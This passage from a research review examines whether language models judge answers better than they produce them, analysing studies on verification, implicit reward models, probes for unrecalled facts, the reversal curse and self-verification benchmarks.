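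For many such problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) states this condition, but Davidson and colleagues call finding solutions "provably harder". If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also judge a candidate by comparing it with their own answer. Someone who can only judge may have to try one candidate after another until they find the right one. If one string in a million is right, random guessing takes a million tries on average.

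By the same reasoning, producing becomes easier when a question has many right answers, because a generator needs only one of them, while a judge has to assess whatever answer it is shown. For example, it is trivial to draw two graphs that differ in structure by giving one an extra line, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure can be much harder.

Some of this theory extends to language models. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that generating text that meets a condition can be NP-hard even when the condition is quick to check and the model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. However, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a case where checking loses this advantage. Suppose a problem has one reference solution, and a judge can check partial solutions and accept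 only steps that lead to it. If there are few possible next steps, a generator can try each one, keep the one the judge accepts, and repeat. A computational gap therefore requires a judge that cannot guide the search this way, for instance because it can only assess complete answers.

Much of this may not apply to the judgements that researchers collect from language models. Complexity theory is about the hardest cases of a problem as it grows, while a benchmark contains particular problems of modest size. Checking the solution to the problem about Arnel's pencils takes much the same arithmetic as solving it. The theory also assumes a checker that follows an exact procedure without mistakes, whereas a model's verdict is a guess. When a researcher reads P(True) straight from the next token, the model cannot write out the steps of a check first.

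*Variation in Verification* (2025) shows that models' success at judging solutions depended on the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the solution, and the judge's own ability to solve such problems. Models are therefore far from exact checkers, such as one for Hamiltonian cycles, which would be unaffected by these factors.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that checking is easier than producing. Three models wrote solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then judged their own steps, and human annotators decided which steps were right. On nearly all the problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. But the comparison doesn't correct for judges that give every step the same verdict, and a model that called every step right would automatically score the same at judging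 as at writing.

### Learning to judge without learning to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a network can learn to recognise right answers without learning to produce them. This would not follow merely from checking being easier in theory.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. The usual kind has an extra output for the score. An implicit reward model is an ordinary language model whose scores come from its own probabilities:

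r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* after training, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. Implicit reward models often judge worse than ordinary reward models, and some researchers had suggested that this is because implicit models must also learn to generate answers.

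Razin and colleagues show that a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even though

π(right answers | x) ≤ π_ref(right answers | x) × exp(δ/β)

That is, the total probability of giving a right answer rises by at most a constant factor. The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the old probabilities of right answers by exp(δ/β), leaving those of wrong answers unchanged, and dividing everything by the new total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The division lowers every score by the same amount, so the margin between right and wrong answers stays exactly δ.

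For example, suppose right answers have a combined probability of one in a million and the factor is 10. Afterwards the model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it still needs about 100,000 attempts to produce a right answer. Even a factor of 1.01 would give a perfect ranking, though with a smaller margin.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will find it. The judgements it covers are also unusual because they compare a model's probabilities before and after training. Ranking answers by the new model's probabilities alone could still put a common wrong answer far above a rare right one. So the theorem doesn't explain why a base model might give a high P(True) to an answer it cannot produce.

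Razin and colleagues then tested this with Pythia-1B, a small base model. They generated random graphs of 10 points, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and trained the model as an implicit reward model on 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect route. On 200 new graphs, it scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a reward model of the usual kind. But when asked to write a route for each of the training and test graphs, the implicit reward model produced no correct routes.

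They sampled one route per graph, so the model might have succeeded very occasionally with more attempts. The judging may also have been easy. These graphs had about 17 of the 45 possible lines, so a route drawn at random would use about six lines that don't exist. If the incorrect routes were like this, the model could have rejected them by roughly estimating how many lines were missing. A computer can search a graph of 10 points instantly, so the model's failure to find a route has little to do with whether P equals NP. The experiment does show that training a network to judge can leave it unable to produce, which explains how one network could do one without the other.

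Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how narrow such judging can be. They trained implicit reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The models ranked every pair correctly when the replies used the wordings from training, but only about 2% of pairs when the replies were paraphrased. Ordinary reward models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly.

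Training a model to judge answers can also make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the view that models are weak at checking their own answers. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 assistants on mathematics, rewarding one for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. The versions trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them (21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one, and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest).

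Training on solving problems improved judging less reliably than the reverse. When the models judged solutions written by another model, this training barely changed the smallest model's accuracy (46%), lowered the middle one's from 60% to 55%, and raised the largest one's from 64% to 69%. In the largest model, this nearly matched the result of training on judging, so the two skills may be less separate in stronger models.

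Learning to judge may have helped here, unlike in the Hamiltonian test, because the models could sometimes solve the problems they learned to judge on. Chen and colleagues discarded problems on which all of a model's attempts were wrong. In the Hamiltonian test, Pythia-1B's attempts apparently included no correct routes that training could make more likely. Learning to recognise a right answer may help a model produce it only if the model already produces it sometimes.

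## Do models recognise correct answers that they fail to give?

A model may never write some correct answers, so researchers supply them alongside wrong ones and measure how the model rates each. These tests show that models recognise some facts they almost never state. The number of such facts found depends heavily on how researchers measure the model's judgement and which wrong answers they include.

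### Answers missing from a thousand attempts

Gekhman and colleagues, who introduced the ranking measure K described earlier, put about 1,700 questions to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions ask whom someone married, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Each question has only one correct answer, which is hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked the answers against the reference answer. On average, a model got all 1,000 answers wrong for 56% of the questions.

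When the candidates included the reference answer, P(True) was better than the probability of generating an answer at ranking right answers above wrong ones, in all twelve combinations of model and question type. This is good evidence that a model can judge answers better than it produces them, because both scores come from the same model's output probabilities and neither uses labelled examples.

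The probe on the model's activations had a higher K than P(True) in all twelve combinations, with an average relative increase of 40%. The increase was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. The probability of such an answer on any one attempt is probably below about 0.3%. Under stricter conditions, which also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared, the share was 7.2%. Chance can explain little of this, because the models gave more than 200 different answers per question on average on the marriage questions, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

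The table shows what this would be worth to someone who wanted correct answers. The figures are percentages of questions.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer is right | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Probe's top choice among the model's own answers is right | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Probe's top choice is right once the reference answer is added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
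| At least one of the model's own answers is right | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Adding the reference answer to the candidates helps the probe far more than sampling 1,000 answers does. Even with a right answer always among the candidates, the probe scored a wrong one highest on about two thirds of the questions. So these models recognise some answers that they never give, but on most of these questions they show no sign of knowing the answer well enough to pick it out.

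The table also helps explain Gemma's 57%. Gemma's probe chose a right answer less often than Llama's, so its probe's larger lead over P(True) seems to come from Gemma's poor verdicts rather than from an unusually large number of hidden facts.

### What the probe learned from labels

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions outside the test set, each with one right and one wrong answer, so it could not simply have learned the test answers. But it did learn from labels how the activations differ between right and wrong answers, whereas P(True) came from a plain prompt with no worked examples. Part of the 40% may therefore come from making the task clear, which a few labelled examples in the prompt might also have done.

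Gekhman and colleagues define "hidden knowledge" as knowledge that shows up in a model's internal computations but not in any score based on its output probabilities. They tested only three such scores, including P(True), and a better prompt could get the model to express some of the knowledge they classed as hidden.

The choice of training pairs makes the 9% result more convincing in one way. The right answer in each pair was the model's greedy answer, and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature, so the model would usually be less likely to give it. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would rank a correct answer near the bottom if the model never sampled it.

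The training pairs may also have given a small advantage to the answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand. Every right answer in training matched the reference wording, so the probe might have learned to prefer names in this standard form over the odder strings that high-temperature sampling produces. The added answers all had this form, but many of the wrong candidates must have been properly written names too.

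All three models were also post-trained assistants. Gekhman and colleagues chose them because these are the models that people use, but post-training may have caused some of the difficulty in producing answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It reports that fine-tuning a model on questions from a specialist field lowered its score on the open questions of TriviaQA from 65 to 44, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. That looks like a loss of recall without a loss of recognition. However, the open and multiple-choice tests contain different questions, so the training may just have harmed the model's knowledge of trivia more than its knowledge of the subjects in the other two tests.

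### Facts that come out only in context

Calderon and colleagues did not need access to activations, so they could test much larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, with eight attempts per question. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

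Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same text followed by a question. If more than half of its gradable attempts at either are right, Calderon and colleagues say the model encodes the fact. The text resembles the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining, but it does not contain the answer.

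Four more questions test recall without this text. Two ask who the bassist was (the direct question, in two wordings), and two ask which band Paterson formed (the reverse question). To count as knowing the fact, a model has to get more than half of its attempts right on each of the four.

By these standards, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. But without thinking, the step in which a model writes out intermediate text before answering, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Even with thinking, the figures were 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models get facts wrong mostly because they fail to recall what they have encoded.

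The definitions account for some of this difference, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had an 85% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would encode 98% of the facts and know only 52%, even though no test was harder than another. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect must be smaller. The gap is also smaller when only the direct questions are counted. GPT-5 passed both wordings for 83% of the facts it encoded, compared with about 65% for all four questions.

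The comparison between popular and obscure facts is more convincing because it uses the same definitions for both. GPT-5 encoded 98% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 91% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 78% of the popular ones but only 53% of the obscure ones. So obscurity reduces recall far more than completion in context. This resembles the middle regime that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a model can judge a fact but not state it.

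In smaller models, missing knowledge is the larger problem. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The share of facts that it encoded but could not recall, even with step-by-step reasoning, rose from 13% to 32%. A larger model can thus have more unrecalled facts to elicit, simply because it has stored more.

### How much thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts that it did not encode. Calderon and colleagues argue from this gap that thinking mainly helps models reach stored facts. If it mainly helped them derive answers from other facts, recovery should depend less on whether the model had stored the fact in question. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive, since a model that lacks a fact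 may also lack the related facts needed to derive it.

Thinking may also let a model search for an answer that it recognises, but the experiments do not show whether this happens. Prompting Gemma 3, which was not specially trained to think, to reason step by step made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but it also made the answers less consistent. More varied guessing would have the same effects.

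These gains are compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding that more reasoning effort did not help GPT 5.4 recall figures such as basketball scores. Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared no thinking with the default amount, and most of the benefit may come from doing some thinking rather than none. The type of fact probably also matters. Recalling a band's early history might help a model recall the bassist's name, but few related facts would help it recall the final score of a game.

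### Reversed questions

The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions, with three wrong options each. They test recognition more directly than completing a text does. Without options to choose from, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models, as the reversal curse would predict. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

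The table shows the results for three models without thinking, as percentages of the facts each model encodes. A model has to pass both wordings of a question. The last column applies a correction that Calderon and colleagues do not make, which assumes that a model still passes a quarter of the time when it does not recognise the answer. This assumption is harsh, because passing requires choosing the right option in most of eight attempts, with the options in a different order each time.

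| Model | Question | Answers it | Picks the right option | Picks it, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | direct | 83.0 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 | reverse | 74.0 | 90.7 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | direct | 85.9 | 85.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | reverse | 77.4 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | direct | 88.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | reverse | 83.0 | 96.0 | 94.7 |

On direct questions, the two GPT models were hardly better at picking the answer than at giving it, and after the correction they were slightly worse. On reverse questions, all three models were better at picking the answer, by 12 to 14 points even after the correction. The gap between picking and giving answers is therefore clear mainly for questions that reverse the order in which the model probably read the fact.

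Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, and that models do store the link between two names in both directions. The second conclusion does not quite follow. Once the options include "Love and Money", the model can use the link it learned, from the band to its bassist, to recognise the answer to the reverse question without having stored anything in reverse. This would also explain why recognition helps most here, since the supplied answer is the cue that the reverse question lacks.

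Some of the wrong options may also have been easy to reject. The reverse question about Paterson asks which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again. If such options were common, they would make reverse questions look easier than they are.

Multiple choice can also understate what a model has stored. With thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered 95% of the direct questions about facts it encoded, but without thinking it could pick out the correct answer for only 86%. So for at least some facts, the model can produce the answer with thinking even though it fails to recognise it without thinking.

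### Common misconceptions

The tests so far use facts that may appear only a few times in a model's training data. TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, poses a different problem, because both the truth and the misconception may appear many times in the training data.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential comparison of judging and producing answers on this dataset. It used LLaMA-7B, a base model, and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, but only 31.6% of the answers the model wrote itself were true. When the model was given a set of possible answers, the one it assigned the highest probability was true for only 25.7% of questions.

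Comparing 83.3% with 31.6% overstates the gap. The dataset averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so labelling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. Li and colleagues also split the data randomly by answer, not by question, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test data. True answers to the same question often resemble each other, so the probe may have classified some correctly by matching their wording to answers it had seen labelled true.

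Li and colleagues also changed the activations while the model was writing, by shifting the outputs of the most informative heads in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. With labels from 5% of the questions, this raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, a shift in a random direction left the share almost unchanged, at 32.3%. So the pattern they had found with the probes could affect what the model wrote, as well as being useful to a classifier.

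Few-shot prompting with labelled questions did just as well, though, with 49.5% true answers. It did better than the shift when Li and colleagues also scored whether answers were informative, which penalises replies such as "I have no comment". Combining the two raised the share of true answers only slightly, to 53.5%. Much of the original gap therefore probably arose because the base model hadn't been shown what kind of answer to give. A base model that continues a question with a popular myth may be imitating a text in which someone repeats the myth, so its answer is weak evidence of whether it can tell the myth from the truth.

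### Writing well and choosing badly

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. It argues that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, reading comprehension, common sense and news summaries. In one version of each task, the models wrote a response, which crowd workers marked as acceptable or not. In the other, the models had to choose the right response from several. People also did both versions.

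In 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model wrote acceptable responses more often than people did but chose the right one less often. In seven of those sets, both models did.

This does not contradict the results above, because the comparison is with people and not between a model's own two scores. Suppose people write acceptable summaries 80% of the time and choose correctly 95% of the time, while a model scores 85% and 88%. The model is then better than people at writing and worse at choosing, as the paradox requires, yet it still chooses better than it writes. In the paper's tests with images, the machines' accuracy was in fact higher at choosing than at generating. (Those tests used different systems for the two jobs, so they say nothing about a gap within one model.)

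The two scores would be hard to compare anyway. A response that the model writes counts as correct if a crowd worker finds it acceptable, and many different responses could be acceptable. When the model chooses from a list of responses, it has to pick the one that the dataset marks as correct.

The paper does show that judging can fail badly when the wrong options are plausible. When GPT-4 chose among summaries of news articles, it was right 100% of the time if the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. That is worse than guessing if there are five options or fewer. People stayed accurate in both cases. The mistakes were most common with long texts, where a judge has to check a response against many details. Recognising a bassist's name doesn't require such checking, so success on short factual answers is weak evidence that a model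 can judge longer work.

The researchers also had models write a text and then answer questions about it. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered such questions more accurately than the models that had written the texts. But this tests reading comprehension, and a model that fails to follow its own story could still recognise the correct answer to a factual question, such as whom somebody married.

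### Does rejecting wrong answers show knowledge of the right one?

A model can pick the correct answer because it is plausible, even if it has not stored the fact being asked about. For example, if the question is whom Umberto I of Italy married, a model that has stored only that he was a nineteenth-century king can reject pop singers and American presidents' wives. If it has also stored that he belonged to the House of Savoy, it may rank the correct answer, "Margherita of Savoy", above other princesses because the names match.

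Partial knowledge of this kind can produce high scores. Imagine a model that can always rule out two of the three wrong options in a multiple-choice question but cannot tell which of the remaining two is right. It gets 50% by guessing between them. If it instead judges single answers, half of them right, and accepts any it cannot rule out, it accepts all the right answers and rejects two thirds of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is then 83%, about the same as the best probe that Li and colleagues found. Its score is still 67% after correcting for chance, because the correction assumes that a model either recognises an answer or guesses blindly.

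Gekhman and colleagues raise a related concern about earlier probes, which researchers often trained on a model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. A model is mostly right on questions it knows and wrong on those it doesn't, so such a probe could learn to detect whether the model knows the question rather than whether a particular answer is right.

K guards against this because it compares only answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, so that the right and wrong answers in each pair concerned equally familiar facts. The wrong candidates came from the model itself, so a crude check for plausibility would not have ruled most of them out. Together with the large number of candidates, this makes the 9% result better evidence of factual knowledge than a high score on a four-option test.

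A reference answer that the model never generates might still stand out from the model's own guesses for some reason other than being correct. Researchers could check this by adding a wrong answer that the model also never generates, such as the spouse of a similar person, and measuring how often the probe ranks it first. If that happened nearly as often as with the reference answer, the probe would be detecting that an answer came from outside the model, not that it was true.

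A model does not always need to know the right answer to label data. If the task is to mark claims as true or false, ruling out implausible claims already produces useful labels. But those labels will be least reliable where the wrong claims are most plausible, and average accuracy over the whole dataset can hide this.

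## Can models pick out the correct answers among their own attempts?

To improve by checking its own work, a model has to reject its own mistakes, which tend to be harder to reject than wrong answers from other sources. When models have been tested on picking among their own attempts, their accuracy has usually risen by a few percentage points on school mathematics and almost not at all on factual questions. Recent reasoning models also gain almost nothing, possibly because they already check their work before answering.

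### The first tests

Kadavath and colleagues ran early tests with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems, supplied the last word of a passage and wrote short Python programs. They then judged each answer by P(True). Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that judging improves faster than answering as models grow.

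Kadavath and colleagues also found that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it accepts and what it rejects, or that models are overconfident about their own answers. A base model also has no explicit way of telling its own text from text somebody else wrote.

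The model judged answers better when the prompt included five of its own. One example prompt contains the question of who was the third president of the United States, followed by James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and then the question of whether Monroe is right. Including these answers helped a lot with short answers but less with mathematics and programs.

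Some of the improvement may come from counting how often each answer appears. Jefferson is both the right answer and the only one that appears twice. Kadavath and colleagues used a fixed prompt with six worked examples, and in all six the proposed answer is right exactly when it appears three times among the five ideas. A model could learn to accept the most common answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls majority voting a weak verifier, which can fail when many samples share the same misconception. Counting would also help less with programs, since two correct programs are rarely identical.

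Kadavath and colleagues pooled the answers to all questions, which is a bigger problem if these results are treated as evidence that a model can choose well among several answers to one question. Pooling rewards a model just for knowing which questions are easy, and the model may be able to tell that without seeing the answers. In another experiment, they trained the largest model to predict from a trivia question alone whether it would answer correctly. About 86% of the time, it gave a higher score to a question it mostly got right than to one it mostly got wrong.

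### Small gains on school mathematics

Song and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only answers to the same question. They sampled 128 answers per question from each base model, had that model judge each answer once, and measured the gain in accuracy from filtering. For GSM8K they tested 21 models with several ways of judging. One used the probability of the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then gave a verdict or a score out of ten. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared two solutions at a time.

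With written verdicts, 20 of the 21 models gained between 0.2 and 4.1 percentage points in accuracy. The exception was the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, whose accuracy was practically unchanged.

Song and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that small models cannot improve by judging their own answers. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained only 0.2 points each with written verdicts, but gained 4.6 and 2.3 points respectively when the researchers instead kept the 30% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct". These models may have had some ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but not to write a useful critique.

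The study's best-known finding is that the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement, grows with the amount of compute used in pretraining. This held for some ways of judging, including scores out of ten. The table shows the results for Qwen-2 with those scores. I added the last column, which estimates how many times more often the judge accepted a right answer than a wrong one. I assumed that all questions are equally hard, so the estimate is rough.

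| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gap (%) | Right answers accepted, relative to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.03 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 1.12 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 1.12 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 1.16 |

Judging improved from the smallest model to the second smallest, then changed little. Much of the later rise in the relative gap seems to come from better answers, which leave less room for improvement. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute gain did not grow with pretraining compute.

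The judges also scored answers far too high. For every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted, the most common score was ten out of ten.

Some of the gain may come from checking an answer's format rather than its content. The instructions for written verdicts tell the judge to reject any solution without the phrase "The answer is". Song and colleagues found that two of their models lost marks for not giving answers in the required format. A judge could therefore raise measured accuracy without checking any arithmetic.

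### Sudoku

Sudoku is likely to show a larger gain, because anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its solutions raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The post-trained version gained more, rising from 8.2% to 31%.

However, most models gained nothing, and none of the 16 base models with fewer than 70 billion parameters gained more than 0.6 points. Some of the five larger base models also failed to improve. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2 (three or four puzzles), but Llama-3 70B lost accuracy and Llama-2 70B's accuracy fell from 0.9% to zero.

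Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudokus. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Still, the results show that a simple checking procedure helps little if a model cannot carry it out reliably.

### Facts

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no model gained as much as one point, and a few lost about two. Song and colleagues argue that answering such a question and judging an answer to it both require having learned the fact. They judged these answers only by the probability of "Correct", without any written reasoning. The same method raised some models' scores on GSM8K by more than seven points.

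This need not conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' success on trivia, because a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer raises its score only when researchers pool the questions.

Davidson and colleagues reply that there is a real gap for facts, but only for those the model has seen a moderate number of times in training. An average over a whole benchmark could hide this gap, since the benchmark also includes facts the model knows well and facts it has never learned.

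Even so, this gap may be of little use to a model choosing among its own attempts, because judging can help only when the model sometimes gives the right answer. Judging may rarely help in this way with facts, since the models that learned invented facts could at first judge answers that they almost never produced. Davidson and colleagues did not test how well models choose among their own answers.

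Gekhman and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When their probe chose among a model's own 1,000 answers, it gained only one to three points over the greedy answer.

### Choosing one answer out of four

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion. They had 14 models write four answers to each question and then choose the best. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests whose replies GPT-4 scores out of ten. They report that the models' choices were not significantly better than random picks in 54 of 56 comparisons, though their table has only 55 because they left GPT-4 Turbo out of MT-Bench. The two exceptions were Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points.

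A non-significant result does not rule out a gain. Jiang and colleagues made "choosing is no better" their null hypothesis, so they counted a gain only when the evidence for it was strong. On GSM8K, Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points, which was not significant, but most of the gains that Song and colleagues found with written verdicts were about this size. Jiang and colleagues also compared each choice with a single random answer instead of the average of all four, which added unnecessary noise.

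Overall, choosing did better in 28 comparisons, worse in 25 and the same in two. But for the four models that Jiang and colleagues single out as among the strongest (Llama-3 70B, its post-trained version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo), it did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. These gains were small, at most about two points, but their consistency suggests that at least some were real.

The reported p-values for TriviaQA also seem too high. Llama-2 13B gained 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.07. Jiang and colleagues list 17,944 questions, so this is a net gain of about 250. Their test divides the net gain by the square root of the number of questions on which the two methods gave different results. On the full set, that square root is at most 134, so the test statistic is at least about 1.87 and the p-value at most about 0.03, which would make the gain significant. Either the test used fewer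 questions or the reported p-value is wrong.

Another problem is that unreadable choices received the score of the worst candidate. Llama-2 7B made such choices on 26% of TriviaQA questions, and its score was 16.9 points lower when choosing. Without this model, the average difference on TriviaQA goes from −1.0 to +0.2.

The penalty does not fully explain Llama-2 7B's result. Even if every unreadable choice scored zero, only about 27% of its readable choices were right, compared with 37% of answers picked at random. Unless the readable choices were mostly on harder questions, the model was choosing badly.

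Song and colleagues found gains at the same sampling temperature (0.7) that Jiang and colleagues used, which weakens the objection that Jiang and colleagues' temperature was too low. A more serious problem is that Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the four answers included both right and wrong ones, so we cannot tell how much a perfect judge would have improved the results.

The two studies tested five of the same base models on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

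| Model | Accuracy (Song) | Gain from filtering by written verdict (Song) | Accuracy (Jiang) | Gain from choosing one of four (Jiang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | +0.2 | 9.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | +1.1 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | +4.0 | 44.0 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.7 | +2.7 | 38.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 74.2 | +3.9 | 77.7 | +1.1 |

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the two 70B models gained the most, and Llama-2 7B and 13B gained little or nothing. The results differ most clearly for Llama-3 8B. It gained 4.1 points in Song and colleagues' tournament, where it compared two solutions at a time, so it may have struggled to compare four in Jiang and colleagues' single long prompt. But Jiang and colleagues also had two post-trained Llama-2 models score each answer separately, and report that this worked about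 as well as showing all four together.

Better prompts did not reliably help either. Tripling the number of worked examples turned the post-trained Llama-2 7B's 2.8-point loss on GSM8K into a 0.1-point gain, but increased the 13B version's loss from 5.5 points to 6.8.

Two Flan models from Google did much better, gaining four to six points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In pretraining, they learned partly or wholly by filling in missing stretches of text, whereas the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this might explain the difference but caution that the models also differ in their training data. The Flan models' later training also included many classification and multiple-choice tasks, which may have taught them to choose among answers.

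### Models that already check their work

These studies used models that were built before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models, including some trained to reason this way. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and worked on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, science and common sense. Each model wrote out its reasoning both when solving problems and when judging solutions.

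Models gained least from judging their own solutions, more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of models in other families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families of reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models gained more.

Lu and colleagues measure the gain as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. They describe this as the improvement from sampling solutions until the judge accepts one. That is exactly true only if all questions are equally hard, because a judge can also raise the measured gain by rejecting answers to hard questions. Across 144 pairs of models, the measure correlated well with the actual improvement from up to ten attempts. If anything, it should make judges look more useful than they are, so a result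 near zero is fairly strong evidence that these models gained little.

Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They found that post-training made the models better at judging solutions from other model families, but also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

A plausible explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. If, before answering, a model corrects the mistakes it can spot, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones it cannot spot. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This evidence is not conclusive, because the four families differ in many other ways and a phrase like "let me check" does not mean that the model checked anything.

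This conflicts less than it seems to with Song and colleagues' finding that the gap grows with pretraining compute. They studied base models, which have had no such training, and only the relative gap grew. Absolute gains did not rise consistently with model size.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, also reports that even advanced models that write good solutions often struggle to tell whether those solutions are right. Whenever the model's problem-solving stopped improving, its developers had it practise judging its own work, and they report that this made training faster. They also call judging the easier task because it typically earns higher rewards, but a model can earn a fair amount of reward on yes-or-no questions by guessing.

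Chen and colleagues' models, which learned to solve problems by training only on judging, also wrote much shorter solutions than models trained to solve problems, with similar accuracy. Chen and colleagues think the models had become better at recognising when a solution needed checking. However, the researchers had to know which verdicts were right in order to reward them, so this method would not work on problems whose answers nobody knows.

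Lu and colleagues tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the largest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

### When a second look helps

Lu and colleagues found clearly larger gains on mathematics, sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT than on common sense, science and social science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This agrees with Song and colleagues' results on mathematics and facts. But when models judged their own solutions, Lu and colleagues found only small gains on every task.

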